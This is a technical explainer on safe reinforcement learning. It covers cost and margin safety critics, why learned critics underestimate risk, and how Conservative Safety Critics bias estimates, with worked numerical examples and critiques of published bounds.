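# Conservative safety value functions in reinforcement learning: protection against underestimated risk and its cost in task performance

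## Safe reinforcement learning and two kinds of safety value

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to increase that reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid some specified harm, such as a robot colliding with a person or a car leaving the road. Many methods do this with a *safety value function*, which predicts how safe or dangerous the future is from the agent's present situation. The agent usually learns this function from data, so the predictions contain errors. An error that hides danger can lead to a crash, while one that exaggerates danger can slow the agent down or reduce its reward. Designers therefore often bias the function toward predicting danger, which makes its estimates *conservative*. It is hard to decide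 how conservative to make them, because an agent that predicts danger everywhere will hardly move.

### States, rewards and values

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of a robot and the objects around it. In each state the agent takes an *action*, and the rule that picks the action (or gives each action a probability) is its *policy*. The environment then moves to the next state and returns a reward. One run of the task from start to finish is an *episode*. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), describes the standard problem, in which the agent looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted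 value.

A *value function* gives that expected sum from a particular state. One version, Q(s, a), gives the sum when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterward. The agent has to learn Q, and it does so using the fact that the sum from the current state equals the reward of this step plus the discounted sum from the next state.

Q(s, a) = r + γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and E is the average over possible outcomes. In the *Bellman update*, the agent takes a single step, computes the right-hand side with its current estimate of Q, and then moves that estimate part of the way toward the result. This lets the agent learn before an episode ends, but it learns partly from its own estimates, so an error at one state spreads to the estimates for earlier states.

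In modern systems, a neural network called a *critic* produces this estimate. Its training data often come from a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) records the state, action, next state, reward and whether the agent has failed at each step. Methods that reuse steps taken by older versions of the policy (*off-policy* methods) learn more from each step, which matters when steps are expensive or risky.

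### A limit on expected cost

The most common way to add safety is to give each step a *cost* c, zero or positive, alongside its reward. The agent then solves a constrained problem:

maximize expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

The number d is the *cost limit*. In the simulated tasks that *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) examined, an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and d is 25. The walking and running robots incur a cost of 1 at every step above a speed threshold, so a policy can break the speed rule an average of 25 times per episode and still comply. Because the limit applies to the average, single episodes can exceed it. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within the limit, but one episode in ten has a cost of four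 times the limit.

Most algorithms for this problem fold the limit into the objective with a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, an adjustable price on cost:

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

Training alternates between two updates, which Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) write in terms of critics in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*. The policy update favors actions with a high predicted reward minus λ times the predicted cost. The multiplier update then raises λ if expected cost is above d and lowers it, never below zero, if expected cost is below d. Suppose one action has a predicted reward of 10 and a predicted cost of 4, and another has a predicted reward of 7 and no predicted cost. At λ = 0.5, the policy update favors the risky action, which scores 8 against 7. If choices like this push total cost over the limit, λ rises, and at λ = 1 the risky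 action scores only 6, so the update favors the safe one.

The scheme does not guarantee that costs stay within the limit when it uses neural networks. On a navigation task called PointGoal1, the three Lagrangian algorithms that Tetteh and Fleming evaluated finished training with mean costs of 47 to 55, about twice the limit of 25.

### Adding up harm or recording the worst moment

The critic that serves this constrained problem estimates a *cost value*. Its recursion is the one above with cost in place of reward:

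Q_C(s, a) = c + γ E[Q_C(s′, a′)]

If the cost is 1 on failure and 0 otherwise, and failure ends the episode, the undiscounted total cost is either 0 or 1, so its average is the probability of failure. Bharadhwaj and colleagues interpret their critic's output as this probability.

A bound on the sum does not bound the worst moment, a gap that motivates *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Where a single violation is unacceptable, researchers turn to a different quantity, which comes from control theory. It needs a function l(s) that measures the present distance from failure, positive while the system is safe and negative once it has failed. The *margin value* V(s) is the smallest such distance that lies ahead, provided the agent does its best to stay safe:

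V(s) = min{ l(s), max over actions of V(s′) }

The recursion sets V to the smaller of the current margin and the best margin among the next states that the available actions would produce. Unlike the cost value, which describes what the current policy will incur, V describes the best that any policy could achieve. For a fixed policy, one drops the maximum over actions. If other agents or disturbances may push the system toward failure, a minimum over their actions goes inside the maximum.

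Control engineers long computed V on a grid of states, which becomes impractical beyond about six state variables. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) showed how to learn V by reinforcement learning instead. By 2022, one of the methods listed by Ganai and colleagues had handled 112 state variables. Learned versions add a discount because the undiscounted recursion lacks the mathematical property that makes repeated updates converge (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026, *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*).

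The states with V(s) ≥ 0 form the *safe set*, the states from which some policy can avoid failure from then on. This set is smaller than the set of states where failure has not yet occurred. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes a drone that has not hit anything but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. Similarly, a car traveling at 20 meters per second on a straight track, with brakes that slow it by 5 meters per second each second, needs 40 meters to stop. When the car is 30 meters from a wall, its present distance l is still 30, but V is already negative.

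A three-step path shows how the two values differ. Suppose a delivery robot must stay at least one meter from people. Let l be its distance from the nearest person minus one meter, and let each step with l below zero have a cost of 1. There is no discounting, and each path is fixed, so there are no actions to maximize over.

| Path | l at steps 1, 2, 3 (meters) | Cost at each step | Total cost | Smallest margin |
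|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, −0.1, −0.1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.4, −0.9, 0.3 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | −0.9 |
| C | 0.4, 0.05, 0.3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

For path B, the recursions run backward from the last step, where the cost value is 0 and the margin value is 0.3. One step earlier, the cost value is 1 + 0 = 1 and the margin value is min(−0.9, 0.3) = −0.9, and the first step changes neither. The robot passes ten centimeters from a person once on path B, and strays slightly inside the meter twice on path A. Path B is therefore safer by total cost but much worse by margin. B would also be worse under a cost that grew with the depth of the intrusion (0.9, against 0.2 for A), but the benchmark tasks above count violations and ignore their depth.

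Path C is a near miss, but its cost is zero, the same as if the robot had stayed in its charging dock. Hsu and colleagues point out that a critic trained on a failure-or-not signal tends to learn slowly and has to experience failures to learn at all, whereas a margin provides information at every step, including near misses. But someone has to specify the margin l. Bharadhwaj and colleagues needed only a signal for whether the agent has failed, which is far easier to supply for a task like "do not drop the object."

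Randomness also complicates the margin, because the recursion averages over outcomes when chance affects the next state. Ganai and colleagues warn that this average is not meaningful for a rule that the agent must never break, since a random policy has some chance of failure from most states. One remedy they describe is to replace the distance with an indicator of whether the agent has failed. The recursion then gives the probability of failure, which is the special case of the cost value.

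### Which way is cautious

Danger lies at opposite ends of the two scales, so the same numerical error is cautious for one value and reckless for the other.

| | Cost value | Margin value |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts | Total future cost, or probability of failure | Smallest future distance from failure |
| Safer when | Lower | Higher |
| Conservative estimate | Too high | Too low |
| Optimistic error | Too low: cost underestimated | Too high: margin overestimated |

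Papers use "overestimation" for errors in both directions, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues use both words in one phrase, describing a "safety under-estimate (by overestimating the probability of failure)." Sign conventions also differ. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, count violation as positive and take the maximum over time, so their safe states have values of zero or below and a conservative estimate is one that is too high. The only reliable way to avoid confusion is to name the quantity every time, as in "overestimated cost" or "overestimated margin," so the sections below do that and convert every source to the signs used in the table.

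### Where the safety value enters

A safety value can act on an agent at three points, and an optimistic error does different damage at each.

During training, the safety critic shapes the policy through the Lagrangian method, which penalizes each action by its predicted cost times the multiplier λ. If the critic predicts a cost of 10 when the true cost is 30 and the limit is 25, a λ updated from the critic's predictions will fall, and the policy will become even less safe. Some implementations instead update λ from the measured costs of recent episodes. This corrects λ, but the policy still depends on the critic to identify high-cost actions.

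The safety value can also screen actions during data collection, when the policy is still poor and may cause real harm. Bharadhwaj and colleagues had their agent draw actions from its policy until one had a predicted failure probability below a threshold, then execute that action. In practice, the agent drew a hundred candidates and took the one with the lowest prediction, even if none was below the threshold. Li and colleagues, who studied exploration under a cost limit d, treat the limit as binding during data collection as well as in tests. They note that off-policy methods do not automatically stay within the limit during data collection, and that their own method controls exploration costs less well early in training, when the critics are least accurate.

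After training, the safety value can be used in a *safety filter*, a rule that replaces a proposed action when its value indicates too much danger. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides a filter into a monitor that scores the risk, a fallback policy that supplies safe actions, and a mechanism that decides when the fallback takes over. If the margin value is exact and the dynamics are predictable, the filter can simply execute the proposed action when it leads to a state with V ≥ 0, and otherwise execute the action with the highest margin value. Inside the safe set, such a filter intervenes only to prevent an exit. Because it doesn't depend on the task, engineers can build it separately and apply it to any policy, including one that is still learning.

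Filters that intervene at the last possible moment do so abruptly, and if the task policy keeps moving toward the boundary, the control can chatter back and forth. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) presents a gentler filter built on a learned margin value. It limits how quickly the predicted margin may shrink and picks the action closest to the driver's own within that limit. In a car-racing simulator study with 83 people, the filter improved safety and satisfaction compared with no assistance, without making drivers feel less in control. It also felt more comfortable than a last-moment filter and was at least as robust.

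All of this assumes that the filter's predicted safety value is accurate. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists other requirements for a working filter, including up-to-date state estimates and an available corrective action. Overestimating the safety margin can leave the filter without such an action, because it waits for the predicted value to reach zero. By then the system may already have left the true safe set, where no fallback is guaranteed to prevent failure.

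## Why learned safety values are too optimistic, and what a bound prevents

Even if a critic's errors average zero across all actions, its cost predictions will be too low on average for the actions the agent chooses. To stay safe, the agent looks for actions with low predicted cost. An action's predicted cost can be low because the action is safe or because the critic has underestimated it, so the agent chooses underestimated actions disproportionately often.

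### Ten equally dangerous actions

Suppose a state has ten available actions, each with a true cost of 30, and the cost limit is 25, so no action is acceptable. The critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. Each estimate has a probability of 0.16 of being 25 or below. The probability that all ten are above 25 is 0.841 to the tenth power, or about 0.18, so at least one action looks acceptable with probability 0.82. The lowest of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected lowest estimate is about 22.3.

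The bias grows with the number of actions, from 0.85 standard deviations for three to 2.51 for a hundred, where the expected lowest estimate is about 17.5. Bharadhwaj and colleagues built an agent that screened a hundred candidate actions at every step, which gave it many chances to choose one whose risk it underestimated. Errors on similar actions tend to be similar, which reduces the bias but does not remove it.

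If we add a margin of 10 to every estimate before comparing it with the limit, an action passes only if its original estimate is 15 or less, which is three standard deviations below its true cost. The chance that at least one of the ten actions passes falls from 0.82 to about 0.013. However, the same margin would also reject most actions with a true cost of 20, which would reduce reward.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis, where a firm that picks the project with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth somewhat less than estimated.

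Robots usually choose from a continuous range of actions, so the policy follows the critic's slope toward lower predicted cost instead of picking the minimum from a list. Errors in the critic distort that slope. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) apply an argument from earlier work on reward to cost. They compare a policy that follows the true slope with one that follows the critic's. If the critic does not overestimate the first policy's cost on average, then after a small enough step it underestimates the second policy's cost or, at best, gets it right.

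### Overestimated reward and underestimated cost

Researchers first studied this error in reward estimates. In Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, the Bellman update uses the highest estimated value among the next actions, so it tends to use overestimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) traces the analysis to Thrun and Schwartz (1993), who showed that errors spread evenly between −ε and ε can inflate each update by up to γε(m − 1)/(m + 1), where γ is the discount factor and m is the number of actions. For ten actions and γ close to 1, that is about 0.82ε.

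van Hasselt and colleagues then measured the effect in DQN, a neural network that had learned to play Atari games from screen images. Its value estimates ended up well above the returns that its policy actually earned. In two games with extreme overestimation, scores dropped when the overestimation began.

Their remedy uses one set of estimates to select the action and another to evaluate it. In the ten-action example, a second, independent set would on average put the cost of the selected action at its true value of 30. Independence is hard to get in practice. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, point out that the 2015 version takes its second estimate from a delayed copy of the same network, so the errors remain correlated and overestimation persists. Their own version, which trains two value functions, reduced overestimation further and beat the older method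 in 47 of 57 Atari games. But an unbiased evaluation would not be enough for safety, because in the example the second estimate would still be 25 or lower in 16% of cases, when the true cost is 30.

A Lagrangian agent selects for both errors at once. If e_r is the error in the reward estimate and e_c the error in the cost estimate, its score for an action, predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost, equals

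true score + e_r − λe_c

An action scores better than it should if its reward is overestimated (positive e_r) or its cost is underestimated (negative e_c), so the objective favors both errors in the same way. Li and colleagues also make this point in their work on constrained exploration.

The strength of the selection depends on λ. Give the ten actions equal true rewards, and let the reward estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 as well. The action with the highest score then has the following predicted cost on average:

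| λ | Predicted cost of the chosen action | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 26.6 | 30 |
| 1 | 24.6 | 30 |
| 5 | 22.5 | 30 |

At λ = 0 the agent ignores cost, so errors in the cost estimate don't affect its choice. At λ = 1 the chosen action's estimated cost is already within the limit of 25. The algorithm raises λ when cost is too high, but a higher λ also makes the agent more strongly favor actions whose cost is underestimated.

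Cost estimates are also sensitive to constant errors that do not matter in reward estimates. The update to the multiplier λ compares estimated cost with a fixed limit, so subtracting 5 from every cost estimate can make a violation look like compliance. Adding 5 to every reward estimate changes no choice, because only the order of the actions counts. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that even a small error in estimated cost can move λ in the wrong direction.

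### How the error spreads and why data do not remove it

The Bellman update copies the error to earlier states. If the policy chose its next action because of an underestimate, the training target for the current action is also too low. In the ten-action example with γ = 0.99, the state one step earlier inherits an average error of about −7.6. If every state offers ten such actions and the critic makes fresh errors of the same size at each, the error grows to about −15.2 two steps back and −22.6 three steps back. This is a worst case, since training data normally correct part of the error, but it shows how a moderate error near a hazard can become a large one in earlier states, where the agent still has time to turn away.

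Gaps in the data can produce this bias even without random noise. Van Hasselt and colleagues fitted curves to the exact true values of ten actions, leaving out different states for each action. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible curve matched every sample but made larger errors between them.

Failures are rare, so safety data often lack examples of the failures a critic most needs to learn about. Suppose an action leads to failure 2% of the time and the agent has tried it 50 times. With probability 0.36, the data contain no failures for that action, and a critic that fits the data will predict no risk. If there are ten such actions, the chance that at least one has no recorded failures is about 99%, and an agent that minimizes predicted risk will choose an action with no recorded failures.

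A critic can also underestimate the cost of actions missing from its data. When it learns from a replay buffer, its target includes an estimated cost for the action that the *current* policy would take in a stored state. If no earlier policy took that action there, the network extrapolates, and no recorded cost contradicts it. An agent that is still collecting data will eventually try the action and correct the estimate, but only by incurring the cost. Policy optimization then moves on to the next underestimate. If the agent learns only from a fixed dataset, or has finished training, nothing corrects the estimate.

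### Measured underestimation and its effect on violations

Researchers measure the error by running the current policy many times and subtracting its average discounted cost from the critic's prediction. Gao and colleagues did this for two established algorithms, CPO and PID Lagrangian, using 1,000 episodes per measurement. CPO limits how far each update may move the policy, and PID Lagrangian adjusts λ with a feedback controller. The critics in both algorithms consistently underestimated cost during training across several environments. Both algorithms learn from data collected by the current policy, so the error does not depend on a replay buffer.

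Wu and colleagues argue that old data should worsen the underestimation, because the critic has to judge the current policy from what earlier policies did. They compared the cost estimates of SAC-Lag, a Lagrangian version of a popular off-policy algorithm, with averages over 100 episodes. The estimates were severely low, and the policy complied poorly with the cost limit. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) mapped predicted cost across a simulated driving course and compared it with the true cost. An ordinary safety critic underestimated cost at the boundaries of the hazards, where an agent most needs the prediction.

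Li and colleagues found the same pattern over time in navigation tasks with sparse costs. Critics underestimated cost early in training, and the agents exceeded the cost limit in the same period. They conclude that underestimation, rather than the way the agent explores, is the main bottleneck in such tasks. The timing alone is weak evidence for this, since policies also perform badly early in training for other reasons.

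Experiments that change the estimate are more informative. Wu and colleagues raised the predicted cost by a multiple of the disagreement among several critics. When they set that multiple to zero, violations increased significantly, and on two tasks the agent never learned a policy that met the limit. Gao and colleagues' method, MICE, adds an extra cost to states that resemble unsafe states from the agent's recent past. In eight simulated tasks with a limit of 25, MICE reduced violations while earning about as much reward as existing methods, or more. In the four tasks with a speed limit, it stayed within the limit throughout training. Where Gao and colleagues measured the estimation error, it moved close to zero.

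MICE also penalizes the agent for approaching known hazards, so some of the improvement may come from the penalty rather than from better prediction. In a control experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced this penalty with a constant. Reward fell, and a constant of 5 produced more violations than a constant of 3. A constant penalizes safe and dangerous actions equally, so the policy cannot learn from it which ones to avoid.

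Benchmarks give a more mixed picture. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) is a software library for comparing safe reinforcement learning algorithms. Its benchmark of off-policy methods, which reuse old data, covers six Lagrangian variants on ten tasks with a cost limit of 25 (OmniSafe, *Off-Policy Algorithms*). The average cost exceeds the limit in 19 of the 60 combinations. The worst average is 92, with a standard deviation of 78, for a PID version of SAC on a hopping robot. Plain SAC-Lag, however, exceeds the limit on only one task. Li and colleagues cite OmniSafe as evidence that off-policy methods struggle to meet cost limits, which is a rather strong reading of these figures. The benchmark also doesn't measure the critics' errors, so it cannot show how many of the 19 cases result from underestimated cost.

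In *Safer Reinforcement Learning by Going Off-policy*, Kuznetsov found that off-policy methods had better safety metrics than on-policy methods at the same level of performance across 30 environments. Kuznetsov argues that an algorithm that learns in fewer steps has fewer opportunities to do harm. This is compatible with biased critics, because an agent that trains for a tenth as many steps can cause less total harm even if each step is riskier.

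### What a bound guarantees

Designers cannot make a critic exact, but they can try to control the direction of its errors. Let Q be the true cost and Q̂ the estimate, and suppose that Q̂(s, a) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state and action. The agent accepts an action only if its estimated cost is within the limit d. For every accepted action,

Q(s, a) ≤ Q̂(s, a) ≤ d

so the true cost is within the limit too. The proof does not depend on how the agent found the action. It could have searched a million candidates for the lowest estimate, and the inequality would still hold for the one it chose. That is exactly the protection that an unbiased estimate lacks.

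The same reasoning applies to whole policies, because averaging both sides over states and actions preserves the inequality. Wu and colleagues state in set notation that the policies that meet the limit according to the upper bound are a subset of those that truly meet it. For a margin value, the inequalities reverse. If the estimated margin never exceeds the true one, every state with an estimated margin of at least zero is in the safe set.

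The Bellman update also preserves an upper bound. If the estimate is at least the true cost at every possible next step, then the immediate cost plus the discounted estimate is at least the true cost of the current action. The update therefore carries conservative estimates back to earlier states, just as it does optimistic errors. However, a neural network fits its targets only approximately, and a fitting error can break the bound at any state.

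The guarantee has two limits. First, Q is defined for a particular policy, so the old estimate may no longer be a bound once training changes the policy. Second, the proof does not cover an agent that finds no acceptable action. In the ten-action example, a valid bound rejects all ten actions, so the agent needs a fallback. If it falls back on the action with the lowest estimate, the margin of 10 does not affect its choice, because adding the same number to all ten estimates does not change which one is lowest.

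The bound must also apply to cost itself. Li, Zanger and colleagues (2026) warn in *COP-Q* that a cautious estimate of a combined score can still be optimistic about safety. Suppose the score is reward minus λ times cost, with λ = 1. For the same action, one critic predicts a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, while another predicts a reward of 5 and no cost. The scores are 6 and 5. An agent that uses the critic with the lower score also adopts its prediction of zero cost.

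### Everywhere, with high probability, or on average

The proof requires a bound at every state and action. Learned critics rarely come with one, and weaker bounds protect less.

A bound that holds for each action with high probability is less likely to hold for all actions at once. In the ten-action example, adding 10 to an estimate makes it at least as high as the true cost with probability 0.977, but the probability that this holds for all ten actions is only 0.79. An agent that seeks low estimates tends to choose the exceptions. The chance of accepting an action was still only 0.013, because the true cost of 30 is well above the limit and an action would be accepted only if its cost were underestimated by 15 or more. If the true costs had been 26, the chance would have been 0.13, although the violation would have been small. Over 100 decisions like the original one, with independent errors,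 the agent accepts at least one unacceptable action with probability 0.74.

A stronger guarantee covers all actions simultaneously with high probability, but requires a larger margin. When it holds, the proof applies to any action the agent chooses. To keep the chance of any underestimate among the ten actions below 1%, that 1% can be divided equally, leaving 0.1% for each action. This requires a margin of about 15.5, compared with 11.6 for a single action. A continuous range contains infinitely many actions, so the 1% can't be divided this way, and the guarantee needs an assumption about how sharply cost can change between neighboring actions.

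These calculations assume that the size of the errors is known, but in practice it also has to be estimated using the critics. Wu and colleagues describe their raised estimate as an approximate upper bound with high confidence, but on one navigation task it did not exceed the true cost early in training, which they attribute to costs being sparse in that task. When several critics have all been trained on few failures, their cost estimates can be similar and too low, so a margin based on the differences between them adds little protection.

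Weakest of all is a bound that holds only on average. Two actions are enough to show why. The limit is again 25.

| Action | True cost | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 24 |
| Average | 25 | 27 |

The average estimate is above the average true cost, so the bound holds for a policy that takes both actions equally often. But an agent that accepts only actions with an estimated cost of 25 or less rejects the safe action and always takes the dangerous one, B. Its estimated cost is 24, while its true cost is 40. The bound fails because optimization changed the mix of actions it was averaged over. To protect the agent in this state, the bound would have to hold on average for every policy, including one that always takes B, so it would have to hold for B itself.

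The same bias occurs with more than two actions. A theorem by van Hasselt and colleagues, restated here for cost, applies to any m actions that have the same true cost. If the estimates are correct on average but not all correct, with a mean squared error of C, the lowest estimate is below the true cost by at least the square root of C/(m − 1). This holds even if the errors are not independent, and whatever their source. For ten actions and a mean squared error of 25, the lowest estimate is at least 1.67 too low. With the independent errors of the earlier example, it is 7.7 too low on average.

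## Raising the predicted risk of untried actions

Critics tend to make their worst errors on actions the agent has rarely or never taken. One family of methods therefore raises the predicted risk of an action according to how rare it is in the data. The first was Conservative Safety Critics, an algorithm by Bharadhwaj and colleagues. They took the mechanism from work on rewards and reversed its sign, so that it raises estimates instead of lowering them.

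### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed dataset, so nothing corrects an overestimated reward for an action that the data lack. Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty to the critic's training objective:

minimize α(E_π[Q(s, a)] − E_data[Q(s, a)]) + ½ E_data[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

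The squared term fits the critic to its Bellman targets, as usual. E_data averages over the recorded actions, and E_π averages over the actions the current policy would take in the same states. Minimizing the bracket lowers the predicted reward of the policy's actions and raises that of the recorded ones. The weight α sets the strength of this effect.

If the critic is a table with one entry per state and action, the result has an exact form. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, and β(a|s) the share of that action in the data for that state. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

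Q(s, a) = target − α(π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1)

If the policy takes an action five times as often as it appears in the data, the action's estimate falls by 4α, and if the policy takes it half as often, the estimate rises by α/2. Averaged over the policy's own actions, the estimates fall unless the policy matches the data exactly, in which case the average change is zero.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, once α is large enough to outweigh sampling error, the policy's average estimated value is no higher than its true value. With more data, a smaller α is enough. They also prove that a simpler penalty, which lowers the estimated values of the policy's actions without raising those of recorded actions, gives a bound for each individual action. They preferred the average bound because the stricter one underestimates reward more than policy training needs. The proofs assume that every action appears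 in the data.

The method roughly matched the best earlier ones on datasets from a single policy and did much better than them on datasets that mixed data from different policies. With data from a random policy and an expert, it reached a normalized score of 91 on a simulated walking robot, compared with 2.7 for the best earlier method.

### Reversing the sign

For a cost value, caution means a higher estimate, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues swapped the two averages in the bracket:

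minimize α(E_data[Q_C(s, a)] − E_π[Q_C(s, a)]) + ½ E_data[(Q_C(s, a) − target)²]

The target is now the failure label, 0 or 1, plus the discounted estimate for the next step. Minimizing the bracketed term raises the predicted failure probability for actions the current policy would take and lowers it for actions in the replay buffer. When the estimates are stored in a table, each one shifts by +α(π/β − 1).

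Suppose a car can brake or swerve, and each action has a true failure probability of 0.10. Most of the actions in the data are braking, while the current policy chooses each equally often. With α = 0.05, and ignoring any changes carried back from later states, the estimates are as follows.

| | Share of the data | Share under the current policy | True failure probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
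| Brake | 90% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.078 |
| Swerve | 10% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.300 |
| Average over the current policy | | | 0.10 | 0.189 |
| Average over the data | | | 0.10 | 0.100 |

The critic now overestimates the current policy's risk, as intended, and nearly all of the overestimate comes from the unfamiliar action. But it slightly underestimates the risk of braking. If the true risk of braking were 0.12 and the limit 0.10, the estimate would be 0.098 and braking would be allowed. The method therefore gives a bound only on the policy's average risk, which is the weakest kind of bound described above.

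If an action never appears in the data, the denominator of the ratio π/β is zero. No recorded outcome keeps the estimated risk low, so it rises to the cap of 1 that Bharadhwaj and colleagues place on Q_C. A neural network does not store a separate estimate for each action, so raising one estimate also raises those of similar actions. Bethell and colleagues later measured flattened cost estimates in critics of this type.

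### From the critic to the policy

Training runs in rounds. At the start of each round the agent sets a threshold for the actions it may execute:

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V̂_C)

Here χ is the limit on the probability of failure in an episode, and V̂_C is the share of episodes that ended in failure during the previous round. The more episodes failed in that round, the lower the threshold. It is also very small. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and V̂_C = 0.01, an action passes only if its predicted failure probability is at most 0.0002. If V̂_C exceeds χ, the threshold is negative and no action can pass.

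Although the threshold ε is important in the proof, its value doesn't affect which action the agent executes, because the agent takes the candidate with the lowest predicted risk even if none of the hundred passes. The penalty can change the choice, because raising the predicted risk of unfamiliar actions alters the order of the candidates.

After collecting data, the agent updates its policy to seek higher reward under two restrictions. One is that the new policy must stay close to the old one, with a *Kullback-Leibler divergence* (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) of at most δ = 0.01. Within this limit, a policy that takes two actions equally often could move to about 57% and 43%. If a step exceeds δ, the agent shrinks it repeatedly, up to 20 times, and keeps the old policy if that fails.

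The other restriction concerns predicted failures:

V̂_C + E[Â_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ χ

Â_C is the critic's estimate of the *cost advantage*, which is how much an action's predicted cost exceeds the average over the old policy's actions in the same state. A positive average means the new policy would fail more often than the old one. Dividing by 1 − γ turns a difference at one step into a difference over a whole episode. The threshold also comes from this inequality. Costs are never negative, so an action's advantage is at most its Q_C, and the inequality holds if every action has a Q_C of at most ε.

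A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces this second restriction and should rise while the left-hand side exceeds χ. The formula in the paper's appendix has the opposite sign, which would reduce the penalty for failure when failures are too frequent. This is presumably a misprint, since gradient descent on the stated objective gives the correct sign.

### The bound on failures

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that after each policy update, with high probability,

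V_C(new policy) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1 − γ)²

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V_C | True probability that an episode ends in failure |
| χ | The limit on that probability |
| ζ | Sampling error in the failure rate measured in the last round; it shrinks with more samples |
| Δ | Amount by which the critic overestimates the new policy's average cost advantage |
| γ | Discount factor |
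| δ | Largest divergence allowed between the old and new policies |
| ε_C | Largest size, in any state, of the new policy's true average cost advantage |

The last term accounts for the error from using old data. The agent estimates the new policy's risk in the states that the old policy visited, but the new policy will visit somewhat different ones. The larger the step and the more risk can change in a single state, the worse that estimate may be. The critic's overestimation, Δ, has to make up for this error.

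With the paper's γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, and a small ε_C of 0.01, the last term is 0.141 × 0.99 × 0.01/0.0001, or about 14. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until Δ/(1 − γ) subtracts about 13, which requires a Δ of 0.13. Lowering the bound to the limit χ requires a Δ of about 0.14. For any ε_C at these settings, the critic must overestimate the new policy's average added risk by about fourteen times the largest true change in any state to reach χ.

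ε_C is unknown before the update, so the paper substitutes the worst case, ε_C = 2. Δ must then exceed 28. But Q_C lies between 0 and 1, so the estimated and true advantages can differ by at most 2. The worst-case version of the guarantee therefore cannot be achieved with the published settings.

A larger α increases Δ, but α multiplies the difference between the policy and the data, which the limit on policy steps keeps small. When the probability of one of two actions rises from 50% to 57%, the sum of π(π/β − 1) over both actions is about 0.02. At α = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, the penalty adds about 0.01 to the predicted advantage, far less than the required 0.14. (Data from older policies in the buffer would make the difference larger.) Smaller steps don't help, because reducing δ by a factor of 100 reduces the required Δ by a factor of 10 but the Δ that the penalty supplies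 by a factor of about 100.

### Raising the estimate and raising the advantage

The bound depends on the advantage, and a higher Q_C does not necessarily mean a higher advantage. If the critic adds 0.2 to the predicted risk of every action in every state, the average for each state also rises by 0.2, so the advantages do not change and Δ = 0.

The appendix of the paper addresses this by rewriting the penalty. When the buffer holds the old policy's data, the difference between the two averages in the bracket equals the average cost advantage of the current policy over the old one. Training therefore raises the advantage directly, so the estimates rise unevenly and the increase does not cancel. In the car example, the penalty raised the current policy's average estimate by 0.089 and left the average over the data unchanged, so the advantage also rose by 0.089. Kumar and colleagues prove a matching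 result for rewards, that with a large enough α the critic overestimates how much better the recorded actions are than the policy's.

The critic overestimates the risk of the policy it was trained against, but the bound requires it to overestimate the risk of the *next* policy, which the optimizer chooses using the critic's estimates. Suppose the next policy brakes 95% of the time. The critic's average estimate for it is 0.95 × 0.078 + 0.05 × 0.300, or 0.089, while the policy's true risk is still 0.10. Δ is then −0.011, which loosens the bound by 1.1 instead of tightening it.

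The proof assumes that Δ is positive without showing it. The main text defines Δ as an average over the old policy's actions, while the appendix averages over the new policy's. This difference obscures the problem, because only the new policy has been selected for low predicted risk. The theorem shows only that the probability of failure stays below the limit if the critic overestimates the new policy's added risk by enough.

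Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge another difference between the practical algorithm and the proof. The agent acts even when no candidate action passes the threshold, so the guarantee fails early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate.

### How a stricter limit slows learning

A second theorem concerns reward. After T policy updates with learning rate η, the gap between the best achievable reward and the policy's reward is at most

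log|A|/(ηT) + 1/((1 − γ)²T) + K(λ₀ + … + λ_{T−1})/(ηT)

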